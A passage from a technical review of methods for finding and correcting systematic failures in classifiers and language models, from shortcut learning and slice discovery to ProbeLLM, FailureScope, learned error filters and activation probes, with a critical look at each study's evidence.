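These gains are much larger than those Jain and colleagues achieved by doubling the weight of flagged images, although the datasets and starting points differ. *LADDER*'s lead over DFR on ordinary photographs is less certain, because Alavi measured 92.2% for DFR on Waterbirds and 89.9% on CelebA, both higher than *LADDER*'s results. The medical results are more striking, but they depend on suitable reports and on image-text models trained for X-rays or mammograms.

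The rule for choosing a last layer is also puzzling when the failure involves a missing feature. An X-ray without a drain has a low score for the drain hypothesis, so the rule may select a last layer designed for another attribute. The gains show that the combined system works, but not that each correction reaches the images it was intended for. *LADDER* also relies on domain experts to validate the proposed biases before the correction.

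### Fixing one shortcut can worsen another

A classifier can use several shortcuts at once. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studies this with the UrbanCars dataset, in which a model has to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background matches the car type 95% of the time, and so does an extra object, such as a stop sign or a cow. Both cues conflict with the car type in only 0.25% of the images.

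Li and colleagues found that many correction methods reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on another. They measured accuracy separately for images with a misleading background, a misleading object or both. The usual measure, accuracy on the worst group, mainly reflects the images in which both cues mislead, so it can hide a decline in the other groups.

Alavi explains this effect with a simple linear model. Each cue has a strength $s$, and training on images that randomise a shortcut removes its influence. If $s_{\text{core}}$ is the strength of the real evidence, the model classifies a group correctly when

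$$M=s_{\text{core}}+\sum_{\text{helpful}}s_j-\sum_{\text{misleading}}s_j>0,$$

where the sums cover only the shortcuts that training has not randomised. Suppose the bird itself has a strength of 2, the background 3 and a watermark 2.5. The table shows $M$ for each group.

| Misleading cues | No correction | Random backgrounds | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Background | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
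| Watermark | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Both | −3.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

At first, a helpful background outweighs a misleading watermark. Randomising the backgrounds removes this help, so the model starts to fail on images with a misleading watermark, but the lowest value of $M$ rises from −3.5 to −0.5. In this model, removing another shortcut never makes the worst group worse, but it can harm other groups.

Real networks showed the same pattern. In the bird classifier with two shortcuts, randomising the background improved accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but reduced accuracy on images with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both the background and the watermark raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2%. The effect was much larger in a cat and dog classifier with eight planted shortcuts, where removing four reduced accuracy by 42.4 points on images in which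 only the other four were misleading.

An engineer should measure every known group before and after a correction, and run slice discovery again on the corrected model, because another pass may reveal a shortcut that an earlier pass missed. In one of Alavi's runs on the bird data, the method identified the watermark only after it had corrected for the background.

Li and colleagues propose training a separate last layer for each shortcut, but someone must list the types of shortcut in advance. Alavi's method suggests candidates from the classifier's mistakes and repeats the correction until it finds no more. With edits that the benchmark's design allows, it raised accuracy on the worst group in UrbanCars from 20.0% to 94.1%, compared with 86.9% for DFR. With automatically generated edits, it reached 72.0%. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted generated edits changed the type of background, so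 correcting a shortcut also requires tools that can change it reliably.

### Whether improvement confirms the diagnosis

A successful correction does not prove that the description was right, because retraining with almost any additional data can help, as happened with the random CIFAR-100 images and the images generated from class names. A fair comparison uses the same number of untargeted examples, the same training procedure and several runs. If the targeted examples help the group no more than the untargeted ones do, the improvement is not evidence for the diagnosis.

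Correcting a model can work even without diagnosing its failures. Alavi trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 12 kinds of rewritten sentences. Training on all 12 equally gave 64.7% accuracy on a difficult test set, compared with 62.8% for training on only the kinds chosen based on the model's mistakes and 59.0% for ordinary training.

If the targeted examples improve the model more than the controls do, this suggests that the description is useful for choosing training examples, but it may not isolate the cause of the failure. Pictures of white cats on grass differ from ordinary cat pictures in both coat colour and background. An engineer could separate the two by training one copy of the model on white cats indoors and another on brown cats on grass, then testing both on white cats on grass. This would show which examples help, but the original model might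 still have failed for another reason.

A correction can fail even when the diagnosis is right. In the CelebA test of blond hair, Alavi's method correctly identified gender as the shortcut, but training on generated edits did not improve accuracy on the worst group, which was 42.8% with the edits and 43.5% without them. None of the three runs trained on edits that changed gender, because an audit had removed those edits in one run and no edits remained in the other two.

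Studies that measure only discovery leave this question open. *CB-SLICE*, for example, lists the connection to model repair as future work. For the chest-drain shortcut, a hospital could extend the erasure test to retraining. It would retrain one copy of the model on X-rays with the drains erased and another on X-rays with similar areas erased instead. If only the first copy improved on new, untreated patients, that would be good evidence that the drains had contributed to the failure.

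## Adapting the methods to language models

The methods described so far test classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. A language model can answer in any words, but its mistakes can still follow a pattern. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, it answered "Montreal". When they asked whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, it answered "South". Both answers are wrong, and the model seems to have treated the colder city as the more northern one each time.

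Grouping these two errors automatically is difficult. "Montreal" and "South" are not classes, so there are no label and prediction frequencies to compare. A model can also word the same answer in many ways, so a person or a program has to judge whether each answer is correct. An embedding of the questions would place these two among other geography questions, most of which the model may answer correctly. Text classifiers have fixed labels, so researchers could adapt the image methods to them with few changes.

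### Text classifiers

In *Discover, Explain, Improve* (2023), Hua, Jin and colleagues built an early benchmark, DEIM, and a mixture model, Edisa. They tested classifiers such as BERT on nine datasets. In one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, the classifier accepted several sentences with faulty prepositions, such as "It is Kim whom Sandy relies."

Edisa replaces Domino's true label with an error distance, $e=y-\hat p$, where $y$ has a 1 for the true class and $\hat p$ contains the predicted probabilities. If the classifier calls an ungrammatical sentence grammatical with 90% confidence, the error distance is (−0.9, 0.9). At 60% confidence it is (−0.6, 0.6). Domino's definite predictions would make these two mistakes look identical. Edisa models the embedding $z$, the error distance and the probabilities with normal distributions, and weights component $j$ by

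$$\pi_j\,P_j(z)^{\gamma}\,P_j(e)^{\lambda_E}\,P_j(\hat p)^{\lambda_Y}.$$

Hua and colleagues fitted each method to labelled examples, then used it to flag new, unlabelled texts that the classifier had probably got wrong. The table shows the average share of flagged texts that the classifier had actually got wrong.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edisa | 63% | 57% | 51% |
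| Domino | 51% | 47% | 38% |
| Lowest confidence | 51% | 50% | 47% |
| Random choice | 31% | 32% | 18% |

Edisa did better than the classifier's confidence, but Domino did not. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Domino because it often flagged more texts, and precision usually falls as a method flags more examples. In one test, Domino flagged 3,159 texts and Edisa flagged 152.

Another experiment shows why the error information matters. Hua and colleagues measured how well each method grouped errors that shared a linguistic feature. Edisa scored 45 and Domino 43, but clustering on embeddings alone scored 30, probably because it grouped sentences by meaning. Clustering on error distances alone scored 33, so neither source of information was enough by itself.

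Both mixture models leave a person to interpret the groups afterwards, whereas in active slice discovery an annotator guides the search. In their experiments on toxic comments, Zhang and colleagues represented each comment in two ways, as an embedding from the language model Llama 3.1 8B and as features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. An SVM or a small neural network learns from the annotator's answers and predicts which other comments belong to the group.

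The best strategies were to request labels for the comments on which this predictor was least certain. They needed fewer labels than choosing comments at random or taking a varied sample. Zhang and colleagues tried three measures of uncertainty, but all three rank the comments identically when there are only two possible answers, in the group or not. The similar results from the three measures therefore don't count as separate evidence.

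The next table shows the best results for comments grouped by readers' "disagree" reactions.

| Representation | Predictor | Accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Embedding | SVM | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| Sparse features | SVM | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The best result used 2% of the 12,504 available labels, but the neural network needed careful tuning, which usually takes further labelled examples. Groups with obvious vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. These accuracies are also hard to interpret without knowing the size of each group. If 80% of comments were outside a group, a predictor that always predicted "no" would be 80% accurate.

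### ProbeLLM: searching for failures in free text

When a model writes free text, Domino can't use its label and prediction terms. It also can't start from the confusion matrix or use its ranking formula, because both depend on those terms. It can still cluster embeddings, and an engineer can rank the clusters by their measured error rates, but Domino needs another way to represent the model's mistakes.

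In *PROBELLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add a written description of the error to each question before computing the embedding. They define a failure mode by how the model fails rather than by the question's topic. Their system, ProbeLLM, also writes its own test questions. A language model starts from an existing benchmark and either looks for a topic unlike those already covered or changes details of an earlier question, such as a name. It can search the web and run Python code to establish the right answer. GPT-5.2 then judges whether the tested model's answer matches the right one.

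ProbeLLM has to divide a limited number of questions between areas where the model often fails and areas it has barely tested. It arranges the questions in a tree, where each new question branches off an earlier one. To decide where to continue, it scores each branch $v$ of a question $u$ by

$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

where $N$ counts the attempts so far, $E$ counts the failures among them and $\beta$ sets the value of exploring. Suppose $\beta=0.5$ and $N(u)=20$. A branch with six failures in ten attempts scores 0.87, and one with a single failure in two attempts scores 1.11. ProbeLLM tries the second branch next because it knows less about it.

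After the search, GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the right one. ProbeLLM embeds this description together with the question and groups the results with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and treats isolated points as noise. A language model then names each group based on a few typical failures and some from the group's edge, each paired with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. For the errors about London and Paris, correct answers about cities with similar climates would show that "geography" is too broad a description.

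Huang and colleagues tested twelve models, starting from five benchmarks. The models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong. These rates measure how well the search finds difficult questions, not how often the models fail in normal use. The table compares the groups ProbeLLM found with those from the original benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark groups | Average size | ProbeLLM groups | Average size |
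|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

For Llama, both sources produced about 240 grouped failures, so a larger number of errors does not explain why ProbeLLM found more groups. But half of its search is designed to find new topics, and the embeddings still contain the questions, so some groups may differ only in topic. Huang and colleagues name one group "Hyperfine Splitting", which is a subject in physics and not a type of mistake. HDBSCAN also left between 32% and 51% of the failures ungrouped in the five models for which they report this figure. On Llama, ProbeLLM did better than two earlier search methods, with 37% of failures ungrouped compared with 61% and 77%.

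*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) separates the mistake from the topic more fully. A language model checks each wrong response step by step, finds the first major error and gives it a short title, such as "Misinterpretation of concept". The method then groups these descriptions. The grouping helps only if the language model diagnoses the errors correctly.

Mistakes by the judge can also create false failure modes. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of those answers. Even if the judge catches every real error, 45 of the 145 recorded failures (31%) are false. If the judge tends to reject a particular number format, these false failures may group together and look like a real failure mode. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by using only questions with answers they can verify, which excludes much of what people ask language models to write.

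### FailureScope: grouping tasks by which models fail

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail on them, without describing the mistakes. This relies on the assumption that tasks with the same pattern of passes and failures require similar abilities. Saban collected 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, with results from 18 models, and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models had failed.

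Each task has a vector of 18 passes and failures and an embedding of its text. FailureScope scales both to length 1, multiplies them by 0.9 and 0.1 respectively, and joins them. The squared distance between two tasks is then

$$d^2=0.81\,d_{\text{results}}^2+0.01\,d_{\text{text}}^2,$$

so the results count 81 times as much as the text. After reducing the number of dimensions, HDBSCAN found 25 clusters, including the parts of one large cluster that Saban split. Most clusters contained tasks from several benchmarks.

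The average silhouette score was only 0.119. For one task, the score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the other tasks in its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the tasks in the nearest other cluster. A task with a score of 0.119 and $b=10$ has $a=8.81$, so it is only slightly closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other one. A low score means the clusters overlap, though the tasks could still have some real structure.

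Saban used a permutation test to check this. The test kept the cluster assignments fixed, shuffled each model's results across the tasks 1,000 times and recalculated the score each time. On a repeat run with 23 clusters, the real score was 0.140 and the shuffled scores averaged −0.085. None of the shuffled scores reached the real one, so $p<0.001$.

This result is weaker than it looks. The clustering algorithm fitted the assignments to the real data but not to the shuffled data, so even clusters fitted to pure noise would probably pass this test. A fairer version would rerun the clustering after every shuffle, which Saban avoided because of the computing time. The test also can't show that the tasks in a cluster share a cause of failure.

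Another problem is that twelve of the 18 models had no results for three of the benchmarks. Saban filled each gap with that model's average, so each of the twelve has the same value for every task in those benchmarks, which makes the tasks look alike. Shuffling the filled-in values would also destroy this artificial similarity, so the similarity may explain part of the significant result. Filling the gaps with zeros instead raised the silhouette score to 0.774 and reduced the number of clusters to ten.

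Saban split the largest cluster, which had 278 tasks. In a check on an earlier version of the clusters, a second language model judged that only 30% of sampled tasks from its parts matched their labels, compared with 93% for arithmetic clusters. Large mixed clusters are unsurprising, because Saban counts 836 of the tasks as universal failures, and tasks that every model fails all have the same pass/fail pattern.

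Some of these failures may also be scoring errors. At least one leading model failed 98.2% of the tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, but only 17.7% of those from the similar HumanEval benchmark. In a cluster about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96% of the tasks and the much older Llama 3 70B failed 7%. Saban selected tasks that leading models had failed, which explains part of this gap, but such a large reversal suggests that someone should check the scoring before interpreting the clusters.

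The clusters helped predict results for new models. Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters without it, and used its results on 50 tasks to rank the clusters by how badly it did on each. The ranking's correlation with the true order was 0.81 when the tasks came from across the clusters, 0.64 when they came evenly from the benchmarks, and 0.34 when they were random. With 500 tasks, other ways of choosing them did better than choosing from across the clusters.

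### Learned filters: how concentrated the errors are

*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) offers more direct evidence that errors concentrate in a few patterns. Its method, PALLA, collects invalid outputs and groups them by the type of error that a compiler or another checker reports. A language model then writes short Python functions that recognise each pattern. PALLA keeps a function only if it catches errors and rarely rejects valid outputs.

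Kim and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the share of invalid outputs that the filters caught in some of the tests. MLIR is a programming language used inside compilers.

| Task | Model | All filters | Top three filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR programs | Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 51.7% |
| Molecules | Gemma 3 12B | 74.3% | 62.4% |
| Summaries without private data | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 95.3% | 75.5% |
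| TypeScript programs | Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 16.5% |
| TypeScript programs | Gemma 3 12B | 4.0% | 0.0% |

One filter for the MLIR programs checked only for three nonexistent operators, yet it caught 35% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors. But how concentrated the errors were varied widely. In TypeScript, Gemma made only 25 errors in 500 programs, too few for PALLA to learn useful filters. Accurate image classifiers present the same problem.

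The patterns were often specific to one model. Filters for MLIR caught 69.4% of errors from the model they were learned on but 24.4% of errors from other models. The gap was smaller for summaries (83.4% and 68.1%) because all the models tended to reveal names. Comparing models, as FailureScope does, would therefore miss some of the differences between their mistakes.

The filters can also prevent errors by rejecting an output as soon as it matches a known pattern. This raised the share of Qwen2.5 1.5B's TypeScript programs that compiled from 16% to 70%. The number of programming problems it solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 16 to 29 out of 50, so the model was not just writing trivial programs. But a program that compiles can still give the wrong answer, and this study does not show that such errors are as concentrated as compilation errors.

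### Mixture models on coding agents

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary Gaussian mixture on a coding agent, a language model that repairs software by running commands. They used the mixture to group the agent's attempts at 500 repairs by ten measurements from its logs, such as the share of steps spent testing and how often the agent edited the same file. They then measured the share of each group's attempts that had the group's most common outcome, success or failure.

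| Repairs solved | All attempts in one group | Gaussian mixture | HDBSCAN | CASPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56.4% | 56.4% | 78.0% | 79.1% | 97.1% |
| 37.8% | 62.2% | 84.2% | 81.3% | 98.4% |
| 71.4% | 71.4% | 74.5% | 80.1% | 98.0% |

The mixture in the last row separated successes from failures hardly better than putting every attempt in one group. Unlike Domino, it formed its groups without using the outcomes. CASPER searched for groups with consistent outcomes, so its high scores on the same data are unsurprising. The experiment supports Domino's central idea that clustering needs error information, but it does not test Domino itself.

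Muse and colleagues also trained an SVM to predict an attempt's success from the same measurements, and used the attempt's signed distance from the SVM's boundary as a score. This score is close to the decision value that Jain and colleagues used, except that Muse and colleagues' boundary was curved.

### Predicting errors from activations

Linear error prediction only needs answers labeled right or wrong, so most of the SVM method also works for free text. An engineer can still give errors and correct answers equal total weight and test the direction on held-out data. But free text has no classes, so the engineer cannot train one SVM per class, and a single classifier for all questions may learn only which topics are difficult.

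Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used linear classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used the model's activations at the end of the question, before it had written anything, and others used only the words in the question. For mathematics problems, the activations of Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B predicted success with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the words. For programming problems, the advantage of activations was often small, and with a version of DeepSeek-R1 the words did slightly better (0.83 against 0.81).

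Predicting a model's success from its activations became harder when the model reasoned for longer. As GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort rose from low to high, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear classifier's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at high effort, so the activations still contained information about success that could not be captured with a single direction.

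A direction learned on one set of questions may not work on another. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) trained a linear classifier on one layer's activations to pick the correct answer to multiple-choice science questions. It was right 68.6% of the time, 6.4 points more often than a method that used only the changes between layers. On other reasoning tests, its lead shrank to 0.9 points. The activations also contained more information about the answers' wording than the changes did, which could help on familiar questions without indicating whether the reasoning was sound. The paper cites earlier work in which directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, so each task will probably need its own classifier.

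Even an accurate error score may not distinguish types of failure. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) examined wrong answers to difficult mathematics problems from models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They restarted each attempt from several points to see whether the model could still reach the right answer. In some attempts, the problem was too hard for the model from the start. In others, the model could have succeeded until one step ruined the solution. The rest were near misses, where the model could still have succeeded from every point tested.

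Subhnil and colleagues' main classifier was a small transformer, which is more flexible than an SVM. It predicted whether answers were correct with an AUC of 0.81, only slightly better than a method that used features of the written text (0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger). For the larger model, it rated 81% of the attempts ruined by one step as probably correct, along with 47% of the near misses. Another classifier, trained differently on the same activations, tended to score the near misses higher than the ruined attempts. The order of the scores therefore depends on the training method and doesn't reliably indicate the type of failure.

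A classifier trained to separate problems too hard for the model from those where one step ruined the attempt did somewhat better, beating the best method without activations by 0.055 AUC for the larger model and 0.049 for the smaller one. But no single classifier located the ruinous step more accurately than a rule based only on the attempt's length. To locate that step, engineers still have to restart the model from many points, which takes much more computing time than reading its activations once.
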